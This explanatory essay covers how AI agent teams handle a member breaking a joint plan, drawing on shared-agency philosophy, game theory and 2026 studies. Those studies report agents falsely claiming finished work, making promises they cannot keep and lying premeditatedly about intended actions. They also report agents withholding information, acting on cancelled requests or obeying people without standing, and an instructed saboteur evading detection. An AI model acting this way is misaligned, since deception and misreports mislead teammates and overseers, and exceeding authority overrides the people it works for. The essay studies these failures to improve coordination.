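# How teams of AI agents should handle a member breaking a joint plan

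## Joint plans, commitments and repeated games

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with tools, that takes many steps towards a goal. Agents increasingly work in teams. They agree on who will do what, and each member then chooses its own actions assuming the others will do their part. Sometimes a member departs from the agreement. It may have lost track of what was agreed, had a tool fail, served its own task at the others' expense, or thought it had found a better idea for everyone. Its teammates then have to decide whether to keep relying on it, and on what terms. If the departure turned out well, they may be inclined to approve it afterwards, but this approval may make the team's next agreement less reliable.

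Philosophers have long asked what it takes for people to share a plan, and game theorists have asked when self-interested players keep their agreements. Both lines of work predate language models and need some adjustment before they fit a team of AI agents.

### Teams of AI agents today

Most of what researchers know about teams of AI agents comes from programming, where tests can show whether the combined work runs. The agents share a repository, which holds a program's files and their history, and send each other messages. *AECP* (2026), a proposed communication protocol for coding agents, describes teams in which a main agent delegates pieces of the work and teams whose members coordinate among themselves.

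Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature that mixes the two. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a lead session starts the teammates, creates a list of tasks and combines the results. Teammates claim tasks from the list and write to each other directly. Each has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, which starts without the lead's earlier conversation. Anthropic advises starting with three to five teammates and giving each a different set of files, because teammates that edit the same file overwrite each other's work.

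Teams can be far larger. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof, working at once and all running on one internal model. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages. Agents can also end up sharing a codebase without anyone having formed a team. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on a curated set of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) by coding agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's.

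An agent working alongside others cannot see most of their unfinished work. It has to write code that will fit code that does not exist yet, and often it knows only what the others have said they will do. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much success drops when agents work without knowing about each other. Some of their tasks required two pieces of code to meet at an interface, meaning the names, inputs and outputs through which one part of a program uses another. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86% of these tasks when it received both halves, while two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, completed 57%. In 53% of the failures, the two halves merged without any visible conflict but did not work together because the agents had chosen different names, inputs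 or data formats. For example, one function might return a list when the code that calls it expects a dictionary. On a harder set of tasks, where both agents had to change the same lines in incompatible ways, success fell from 62% to 16%. Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that demand coordination, so the results do not show how often these failures occur in ordinary work.

Even a simple record of who is doing what can help a lot. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave concurrent agents a shared log stored in the repository, and the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero.

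### What makes a plan joint

A log of intentions only lists individual plans, and philosophers have tried to say what more a joint plan contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* opens with a case from John Searle in which people scattered about a park all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance performed there. An onlooker would see no difference, but only the dancers are doing something together.

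Michael Bratman locates the difference in how the participants' intentions connect. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, takes two people who share an intention to travel to Boston and finds five elements:

1. Each intends that the two of them go.
2. Each intends that they go partly because the other intends it too, which rules out locking one's companion in the trunk of the car.
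3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that each will adjust to the other along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

Bratman offers these as sufficient conditions and allows that another mechanism might serve the same function. This makes the account easier to apply to software, because one can ask whether an agent adjusts its plans to fit its partner's without first settling whether it has intentions in the human sense. *When Plans Collide*, a study of paired language-model agents, uses Bratman's theory in this way. Two agents had to divide shared resources among private projects. Single agents found the best solutions, but pairs consistently missed them because they disclosed too little, failed to form a joint plan, or agreed on one and then dropped it when the time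 came to act.

Margaret Gilbert thinks that intentions of this kind leave something out, however well they interlock. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert 2009) argues that people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", and that an ordinary agreement is enough to create such a commitment. Gilbert illustrates what follows from this commitment with Jack and Sue, who are out walking together. If Jack strides ahead so fast that Sue cannot keep up, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Jack owes it to Sue in particular to keep a suitable pace, and neither can call off the walk without the other's agreement.

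Bratman accepts that obligations often accompany shared plans but denies that they are essential. The members of a string quartet can play well together while each insists that none of them owes the others anything. Two raiders can pillage a village together, and it would be odd to say that the lazy one has wronged the other by slacking. Gilbert replies that the lazy raider does have an obligation, though not a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers find the ban on leaving unilaterally too strong. The dispute matters less for teams of AI agents because they usually make their agreements explicitly, in messages or a task list, and Bratman also expects obligations to arise when parties exchange promises. A team can work from a record of who owes what to whom without settling whether software can have moral obligations.

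Computer scientists reached a similar view when specifying collaborating programs. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) imagine Kate and Dan making dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make dessert together. Neither needs to know the details of the other's recipe, but they have only one pan and cannot both use it at the same time. On this account, a group has a collaborative plan when its members share a belief about how to do the job, at least in outline; each intends that the job get done and that the others succeed in their parts; and individuals or subgroups have plans for the separate pieces. A set of parallel plans lacks the intention that the others succeed. That intention gives Kate a reason to tell Dan that she will need the pan at six.

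A joint plan is an agreed division of actions that each member relies on when choosing its own actions. A commitment is an action within the plan that one member owes to another named member, the creditor, once a stated condition holds. A deviation is any action that does not fit the plan, regardless of its cause or outcome.

### Three agents and an interface

Suppose three coding agents are building a program. Agent A owns the storage module, which saves and looks up records. Agent B owns search, and agent C owns the screens that display results. B's and C's code both call A's lookup function, and the format of the records it returns is the shared interface. The agents agree to work only on their own modules and not to change the interface without first telling the other two.

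Partway through the job, A rewrites the lookup function so that it returns records in a different form, without telling anyone. The code B and C have added to the repository so far happens to work with the new form. All the tests pass, and the program runs twice as fast.

When A was about to change the interface, it owed notice to B and, separately, to C. B could have waived its notice by replying in advance that it did not need to hear about such changes, but A would still have owed notice to C. Neither B nor C waived notice, and A changed the interface without telling them. B and C cannot learn from the good result why A kept quiet. The tests also do not cover code that is not yet in the repository, and C may be an hour into work that assumes the old interface.

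### The prisoner's dilemma

Bratman distinguishes acting together from strategic interaction, in which each party merely acts on its expectations about the others. Game theory is the study of strategic interaction, so it assumes much less than a joint plan. It can be used to work out whether players who care only about their own results would still keep an agreement.

Its best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. For A and B alone, cooperating means keeping to the agreed interface, and defecting means changing it to suit one's own module. The numbers measure how well each outcome serves each player's own aim.

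| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The 5 is the payoff that tempts a player to exploit a partner who keeps the agreement, and the 0 is what that partner gets. A does better by defecting whatever B does, since 5 beats 3 if B cooperates and 1 beats 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by cooperating. An agreement made beforehand doesn't change this if breaking it carries no penalty.

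Repetition can change the answer. Suppose the two play again and again, and each gives the next round a weight δ (delta) compared with the present one. This number between 0 and 1 is the discount factor; one can also read it as the probability that there will be another round. Suppose too that each player cooperates until the other defects and from then on defects for good. A player who always cooperates collects

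3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now takes 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection whenever δ is ½ or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.25, the values are 4 and about 5.3, so a player who expects few future rounds does better by defecting. Permanent retaliation makes the arithmetic simple, but milder responses, such as the tit-for-tat rule of copying the partner's last move, can also sustain cooperation.

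Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Always defecting is also stable, since neither player gains by cooperating alone. If both players know which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in the round before then cannot secure later cooperation, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. People do not always play this way. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the two often cooperated.

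Sullivan, Glass and colleagues (1999), in *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork*, built the same trade-off into a simulation of software teams. Each week the agents received tasks, and some then received outside offers that paid more on average but clashed with a task they had already accepted. When an agent defaulted, the whole team split the cost and the defaulter fell in a ranking. Higher-ranked agents got more valuable tasks in later weeks, so each agent weighed what it could earn now against what a reputation for defaulting would cost it later.

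### Where the model fits a team, and where it does not

The prisoner's dilemma fits best where members answer to different people or get credit for their own part of the work. Two developers who each send an agent into the same codebase may want different things from it, and an agent whose user judges it on the speed of its own module can gain from an interface that suits that module.

Many teams, though, share one goal. If A, B and C care only about the finished program, none of them is tempted to exploit the others, but they still have to make choices that match. Game theorists model this problem with a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each pick "high" or "low". For example, each gets 2 if both pick high, 1 if both pick low, and nothing if they differ. High seems the obvious choice, but standard game theory doesn't fully justify it, because a player who expects the other to pick low should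 pick low too. One proposed remedy is team reasoning, in which each player asks what would be best for the group and does its part. Many failures between coding agents look more like mismatched choices than betrayal. Mediratta and colleagues found that their agents often tried to keep their commitments but failed.

Retaliation is also harder to target in larger teams. In a two-player game, it affects only the player who defected. In a team of three, if B responds to A's change by altering the interface in turn, C is harmed too, even though it did not defect. Larger teams also spread the losses from a default across more members. In the simulation by Sullivan and colleagues, a defaulter in a team of ten bore only a tenth of the direct loss from its default, so loss of rank provided most of the deterrence.

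Unlike the two prisoners, teammates can talk. A could have announced its plan, and B can ask A what happened. Talk is most useful when members' interests agree, because they then have no reason to mislead each other, but it works only if the other member listens in time. When Mediratta and colleagues gave their agents a message channel, about a third of the messages went unread, and the recipient read fewer than a quarter before making its first edit. In a version where each agent also knew its partner's task, pairs that used their messages to assign an owner to the disputed code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for pairs that did not. The pairs were not assigned to these groups at random, so easier tasks may explain part of the gap.

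Members of a team may also be copies of one model. In Claude Code, teammates run on the lead's model unless the user or a setting picks another. Sharing a model weakens the argument for defecting, which assumes that the other player's choice doesn't depend on one's own. If two copies in mirror-image positions were certain to choose alike, they could only both get 3 or both get 1, so both would do better by cooperating. But real teammates are rarely in mirror-image positions, because they have different tasks, instructions and context windows. The mismatched interfaces in the coding experiments came from pairs running the same model.

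The repeated game also requires players that persist across rounds. A teammate in Claude Code may exist for only one session, and Anthropic suggests five or six tasks for each, so the game is short and its end is foreseeable. Resuming a session does not restore the teammates that ran inside it. Expected future rounds can keep such an agent to its commitments only if it cares about what happens after it is gone, or if somebody passes its record to the next agent that runs on the same model or works for the same user.

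The payoff table also doesn't fit what A did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator always leaves the cooperator worse off. A's change left B and C with a program twice as fast, so they have no complaint about the result itself. But they may have lost the assurance that the interface will stay as agreed unless someone tells them otherwise. That loss would show up only in later rounds, when they start checking A's work before building on it or stop giving notice of their own changes.

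## Ways a member can break a joint plan, and how often AI agents do

Agent A deviated from the joint plan when it changed the interface without telling B or C, whatever its reason. B and C still need to know the reason, because it affects what A is likely to do next. An agent that lost track of the agreement may only need a better record of it, while one that remembered the agreement and ignored it could well do so again.

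### Four kinds of deviation

Breaches of a joint plan differ in whether the member could have done what it promised, whether it meant to depart from the plan, and who it expected would benefit.

| Kind | Could it keep the promise when it made it? | Did it intend to deviate? | Whom did it expect to benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Yes | No | Nobody in particular |
| Empty commitment | No | Usually not | Nobody in particular |
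| Self-serving breach | Yes | Yes | Itself, at the others' expense |
| Unilateral change | Yes | Yes | The team |

Slips include failed tool calls and forgotten promises. In an empty commitment, the mistake was making the promise at all, so trying harder would not have helped. The deviation comes later, when the action is due and nothing happens. In a self-serving breach or a unilateral change, the member deliberately deviates without asking. The table leaves out members whom a creditor released beforehand and members who openly refuse a harmful or unauthorized step.

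All three questions concern the moment when the member promised or acted, so a self-serving breach does not count as a unilateral change just because it happened to turn out well.

Suppose A's log shows that it remembered the rule about notice, judged that a faster lookup would help everyone, and skipped the messages to save time. Then A made a unilateral change, and it would still be one even if the new format had broken C's screens. If A failed to give notice because the agreement had dropped out of its context window, that was a slip. If A wanted credit for a fast module and expected C to do the resulting rework, it committed a self-serving breach.

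In a harder variant, A messages B and C before changing the code, but the messaging tool returns an error that A does not read. The plan allowed changes with notice, so the only problem is that the notice was not delivered. This is a slip, even though A changed the interface on purpose. If A finds the error an hour later and decides not to resend the message because C might object, the slip becomes a breach from that point, since A is now withholding notice deliberately.

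In another variant, A expects the new format to double the program's speed and save A an afternoon, but knows that C will lose an hour. This could be either kind of deliberate breach. It is a unilateral change if A would have made it even if the afternoon saved had been someone else's, and self-serving if A acted only for its own saving. Finding out A's motive is a separate problem. In either case, A owed C notice, and C's complaint stands even though the team gained.

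### Promises the agent could never keep

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) named this kind in *Empty Commitments*. They define a commitment as having parties, an action, a condition, a time limit and a way for the creditor to cancel it. A promise to act later is empty if the agent, with the tools and running conditions it has when it makes the promise, has no way to carry out the action in time once the condition holds. Anyone who knows the agent's configuration can therefore spot an empty commitment as soon as it is made.

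An agent on a team can make an empty promise in three ways. It may lack the means, as when it offers to email a log but has no email tool. It may not be running when the action is due, as when an agent whose session ends tonight promises to check the build tomorrow. Or it may promise what another agent will do, as when A tells B that C will leave a file alone, although A cannot commit C to that.

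Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. In a false action claim, the agent says it has done something it has not. In an unanchored promise, the agent has the right tool, such as a scheduler, but never calls it.

They tested for all three with 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay rent or a message when a test run finishes. Four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered the requests with different sets of tools. Each model had 8 to 14 billion parameters. With no tools and no information about when they would run again, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. Most of these failed replies contained an empty commitment, and 8.7% of all replies claimed an action that had not happened. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mainly because it said it could not do what the user asked.

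The rate for the open models is probably somewhat too high, because Tang and colleagues labeled the replies with GPT-6.1 Sol, which flagged too many compared with human annotators. Even with every such disagreement counted in the models' favor, the rate is at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded its own replies, so its low rate deserves some caution. The models made these promises to users in single exchanges, so the rates may differ for promises between teammates.

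Telling the open models plainly that they could not act between messages cut their failures to 25.0% when they had no tools. When they had a scheduler, the same kind of information made no difference. A stricter instruction to schedule the action or decline removed more failures, but it also led models to turn down reminders they could have set. Checking each finished reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones gave the best trade-off. It lowered failures by 42.5 percentage points without tools and raised unnecessary refusals by only 0.8 points with a scheduler. The rewrites removed promises the models had not arranged to keep, but did not make the models use the scheduler.

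### Forgotten and abandoned agreements

Agents also fail to do things they could easily have done. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 652 programming tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same codebase. The features are compatible, but their code overlaps. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

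Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent implementing both features. In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but carried on as if the partner were not doing it.
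- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange information they needed, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

The 32% amounts to 16 runs. It includes cases where the agents never set up an agreement the partner could check, so the share of plainly broken promises may be lower.

In one of these runs, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file, so that it would run before anything else in a function. The agent later reported the work as complete, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner had relied on the report because it could not see the agent's copy of the code. The promise was not empty, since the agent could edit the file, but the report was a false action claim. The agent had little to gain from a false report, because a task counted as a success only if both features worked. A slip seems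 the most likely explanation, although Khatua and colleagues did not test for intent.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not measurably raise the success rate. They often agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. Opening with a plan helped them avoid conflicting edits, which occurred in 29.4% of runs that began with a plan and 51.5% of the others.

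In a negotiation, agents have more reason to break their word. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) had pairs of agents share a limited stock of resources, such as wood and stone, that each needed for private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before both submitted their purchases simultaneously. If they asked for more of a resource together than there was, both got nothing. Each game had four rounds, and the study covered 2,880 rounds.

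Talking raised the agents' joint reward from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best possible where their goals conflicted most. But in 17.1% of rounds, at least one agent abandoned what the two had agreed. That share was 41.7% among rounds where the pair asked for too much and got nothing. By these figures, about 300 of the 492 rounds with an abandoned agreement did not end that way, so checking only whether the pair received a reward would have missed the deviation in those rounds.

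Yao and colleagues found two patterns in the transcripts. Some agents made a slip: they proposed a split, then worked out a new one from scratch at the time of purchase, with no reference to their proposal in their private notes. Others proposed a plan, had it accepted, and went back to maximizing their own reward once they noticed a better option, which looks like a self-serving breach. The 17.1% figure includes both patterns and is based on a language model's labels, which agreed only moderately with human ones.

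Ignorance of the partner's needs does not seem to be the main cause of abandoned agreements. In games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, Yao and colleagues showed both agents all the projects from the start. Mistaken beliefs about the partner nearly vanished, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8% of rounds. *When Plans Collide* studied a similar game and found failures that included disclosing too little and dropping agreed plans. Showing agents each other's projects helps with the first failure but does not prevent the second.

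### Breaking an announcement for gain

Self-serving breaches are easier to identify in games with fixed payoffs, where researchers can calculate who gains and who loses. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six well-known single-round games, in groups of three to five. In the diner's dilemma, for example, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish at the others' expense. In the public-goods game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally.

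Shi and colleagues assigned each model an announcement, told it what the others had announced, and asked what it would actually do. They covered every distinct combination of announcements, asked five times for each, and took the most common answer. If that answer differed from the model's assigned announcement, they counted it as a broken promise.

They then worked out how the change affected the model's own payoff and the group's welfare, assuming everyone else did as announced. This gives four categories. The last column shows how often models made each type of deviation when the game allowed it.

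| Category | Model's own payoff | Group welfare | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% |

Overall, the models broke 56.6% of the announcements, with rates ranging from 29.4% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took a profitable deviation about half as often when it hurt the group as when it did not. Part of that difference comes from the games, because in some of them every profitable deviation hurts the group.

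These rates do not measure how often an agent would break a promise it had chosen to make. The models did not choose their announcements, played no later round, and were told to maximize their own payout. Many of the assigned announcements were also ones that no sensible player would make. GPT-5 broke its announcement in 83% of the public-goods cases. A player that always contributed nothing would have the same rate, because one in six assigned announcements was zero.

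The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements for signs that the model knew it was breaking one. For most models, most of this reasoning showed little or no such awareness. The payoffs in these cases may match a self-serving breach, but a model that never considered its promise did not exactly decide to break it. However, the models could have considered their promises in reasoning they did not write down.

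Whether a deviation is win-win also depends on whether the other members keep their word. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player who volunteers gets 0, and one who holds back gets 1 as long as somebody else volunteers. If nobody does, everyone loses 5. Suppose two of three players have announced that they will volunteer. Either can drop out, gain a point and harm no one, which counts as win-win. But if both drop out, all three players lose 5. Similarly, one unannounced change to the shared interface may do no damage while B and C stick to the old agreement, but two at once may not fit together.

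### Breaches planned in advance

In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose an action after seeing the others' announcements. It then learned what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

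Shi and colleagues counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from what it announced. In groups made up only of GPT-5.2 agents, the agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in the diner's dilemma, and nearly all of those breaches were premeditated. In the volunteer's dilemma they broke 29.2%, and only 4.5% of those breaches were premeditated. In the rest, the agents seem to have changed their plans after hearing from the others. Breaches occurred in 17 combinations of model and game, and in 13 of these most breaches were premeditated.

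No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in a game where the group's reward depends on its least diligent member, but broke 61.9% of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma. The planning prompt may have encouraged some of the broken announcements, since it had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say. Shi and colleagues also note that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its choice, and they warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

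The rate of broken announcements is also a poor measure of harm. In the diner's dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, so all of them did well. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, but their payoffs stayed at the level they would get if everyone ordered the expensive dish, because they mostly kept ordering it and now said so beforehand.

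Mixing models caused a different problem, because Llama tended to treat announcements as commitments and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not. When the others announced the cheap dish in the diner's dilemma, Llama ordered it. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 points a round among four GPT agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, with the most information about the others.

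This pattern depends on the game and the mix of models. In the public-goods game no gap exceeded 0.45 points, and in the diner's dilemma the Llama agents did better than the GPT agents when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents. The result still matters for teams that combine models from different companies. If A says "I will leave the interface alone" only to describe its current plan, and B takes it as a commitment, B will rely on it more than it should. Shi and colleagues did not test whether telling all the agents what an announcement means would fix this.

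### Deviations that help the team, or nobody

None of these experiments isolates the unilateral change. Win-win deviations have the right payoffs, but the models that made them were trying to maximize their own payoffs, so any benefit to the group was incidental. A proper test would give an agent a chance to improve the shared work, a teammate it is obliged to notify, and a working way to ask, then record whether it asked. Until someone runs such a test, we won't know how common A's kind of deviation is.

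An agent can also fail its team without gaining anything. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told groups of ten copies of a model to maximize the group's total revenue. Each agent needed information that others held. Sharing it was clearly best for the group, and the sender lost nothing by sharing it. Yet groups of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as they would have with perfect cooperation, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

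Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. When software answered every request for information, groups of o3 agents reached 95% of the maximum, so they knew how to ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and the agents had to answer them, the groups reached only 15%, because the agents withheld information they could have given at no loss to themselves.

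This withholding does not fit any row of the table of deviations. It did not benefit the agents, so it was not self-serving, and it did not help the team either. The agents had also made no promises to each other; the researchers had told them to cooperate. The result does show that agents given a shared goal in the prompt may still not act on it.

### One uncooperative member

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage a single member can do. They had four agents manage a shared resource, such as a fishery, that runs out if the agents take too much. They instructed one agent to be uncooperative in one of six ways, including open greed, false promises, threats and panic buying. A separate model wrote several plans for this agent, chose the one that scored best on criteria such as personal gain and being hard to detect, and revised it after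 every round.

With four cooperative agents running GPT-4.1-mini, the resource lasted all 12 rounds in every run. With one uncooperative member, it ran out in every run, after 5.2 rounds on average, and the average agent's total harvest fell from 120 units to 48. GPT-5-mini groups with an uncooperative member did slightly better, and the resource lasted in 20% of their runs. Weaker models usually exhausted the resource even when every member cooperated. It lasted in only 20% of runs with Llama 3.3 70B and in none with Mistral 7B.

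Greedy agents, and agents that rushed to take their share first, destroyed the resource fastest. Agents that lied about their intentions took longer to destroy it. The resource lasted longest with an agent instructed to punish others, because that agent behaved well until someone took too much. Under one such plan, though, a single violation led the punisher to take 40 units in every later round, which also hurt the members who had kept to the limit.

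Such a member may be hard to catch. In the March 2026 version, Kulshreshtha and colleagues add that defenses based on language models detected some of the behaviors, but that others remained largely undetectable.

The experiment shows what a determined saboteur can do, since the uncooperative agent was instructed to act that way and had a planner to help it. It does not measure how often agents become uncooperative on their own. Damage to a fishery is also harder to undo than damage to a codebase, where the team can usually restore an earlier version. However, the team cannot as easily recover the work that B and C have already built on a false assumption.

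### Which models the studies tested

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Ministral 3 14B; separately GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Khatua and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2, two Qwen3 models |
| Yao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Qwen 3.5 Flash |
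| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, two Qwen3 models |
| *When Agents Lie* | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Yadav and colleagues | o3, o3-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Mistral 7B |

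Newer models have superseded o3, o3-mini, the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and every GPT, Claude and Gemini model in the table except GPT-6.1 Sol, which belongs to OpenAI's current generation.

Newer models probably make fewer empty commitments, since GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer than the small open models. There is less reason to expect the other kinds of breach to disappear. Mediratta and colleagues still found a large gap between single agents and uninformed pairs with Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than any Claude model in the table. Among the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, general capability was almost unrelated to how well a group cooperated. In the repeated games, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their behavior so much from one game to the next that a team would learn little from either model's average.

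## When a member may depart from the plan

Some departures from a joint plan wrong nobody, such as when B tells A that it no longer needs notice, or when the task turns out to be impossible. Others are harder to judge, such as when a member finds something better to do than what it promised, or concludes that the plan is harmful and refuses to carry it out.

### Release by the creditor

Computer scientists have a standard way to describe who can end a commitment. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes the commitment to the creditor y and must bring about the condition p. The context group G is the community whose rules govern the commitment and which settles disputes about it.

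Singh distinguishes two ways to end a commitment early. The debtor may cancel it, but only as far as the group's policies allow. A policy can permit cancellation at will, forbid it, or permit it only under a stated condition. Alternatively, the creditor or the group may release the debtor, which ends the commitment without counting as either success or failure.

Timing can matter too. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses a scheme in which the agent that made a commitment can end it by cancelling before the triggering condition holds, but violates it by cancelling afterwards. Suppose A has promised to give C some test data once C's screens are ready. A can back out without violating the commitment while C is still working, but not after C has finished. This rule seems too lenient if C designed the screens around the data it expected.

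*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respect the creditor's power to release an agent from a promise, which the paper calls standing. The creditor has standing, as does anyone the creditor has named to decide the matter and anyone the operator's policy allows. A manager does not get it merely by outranking the creditor.

Each test takes place in a scripted workplace channel. An employee asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Someone then tries to cancel the request. After some unrelated messages, the channel shows an automatic notice that the condition has been met. At every step, the assistant can act, check a fact, message someone or wait.

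Wei and colleagues varied the speaker and the message. The speaker was Alice herself, her manager, a colleague Alice had put in charge, another colleague or a bot. Some speakers cancelled outright, some only hinted, some reported that Alice had cancelled, and some claimed that the action had become impossible. In one version, Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. The researchers combined the resulting 15 situations with eight kinds of promise, three wordings, two lengths of delay, and the presence or absence of a written policy, which gave 1,440 episodes. They report results for the 1,080 that they had not used to tune their prompts.

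An assistant can fail these tests in two ways. It can drop a promise because someone without standing told it to, which Wei and colleagues call unauthorized release, or it can carry out a promise after someone with standing has released it, which they call override. An assistant that never dropped a promise would get a perfect score on the first error and the worst possible score on the second.

Without a written policy, two of the smaller open models mostly made the second error. After Alice herself cancelled directly, Qwen3.5 9B went ahead in 69% of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway when the notice arrived a few turns later. Larger models tended to obey whoever cancelled. When a colleague without standing cancelled outright, Qwen3.8 27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When the manager cancelled outright, they dropped it in 97%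 and 100%, respectively. Wei and colleagues did not count the manager cases as errors because, without a policy, it is debatable whether a manager may cancel a subordinate's request.

Five of the six models also let a bystander revive a promise that Alice had cancelled, in 67% to 100% of runs. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 8%. Some models dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Luna in 36%. Some of these failures come from one badly specified task, which asked the assistant to post an announcement but didn't include the text.

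Under the one-paragraph written policy, only the requester or someone they named could cancel, managers had no such authority by default, and the assistant was to check any other cancellation with the requester. The policy largely stopped unauthorized release by the larger models, because they began asking Alice. It helped much less with override, and GPT-6 Luna's override rate rose from 21% to 49%.

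To find out why, the researchers supplied the missing information piece by piece. A note listing the open promise and its creditor reduced unauthorized release. But it raised Gemma 4 12B's override rate from 53% to 74%, because it still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. A note that also recorded the cancellation lowered the rate to 32%.

The researchers then had five of the models keep their own ledger of promises, creditors and changes in status. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of episodes the models handled correctly, which includes telling the creditor when someone else's message had ended the promise.

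| Model | Override, no help | Override, policy | Override, ledger | Accuracy, no help | Accuracy, policy | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67% | 62% | 6% | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4% | 8% | 0% | 35% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 43% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 25% | 24% | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 49% | 0% | 29% | 49% | 83% |
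| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | not tested | 50% | 81% | not tested |

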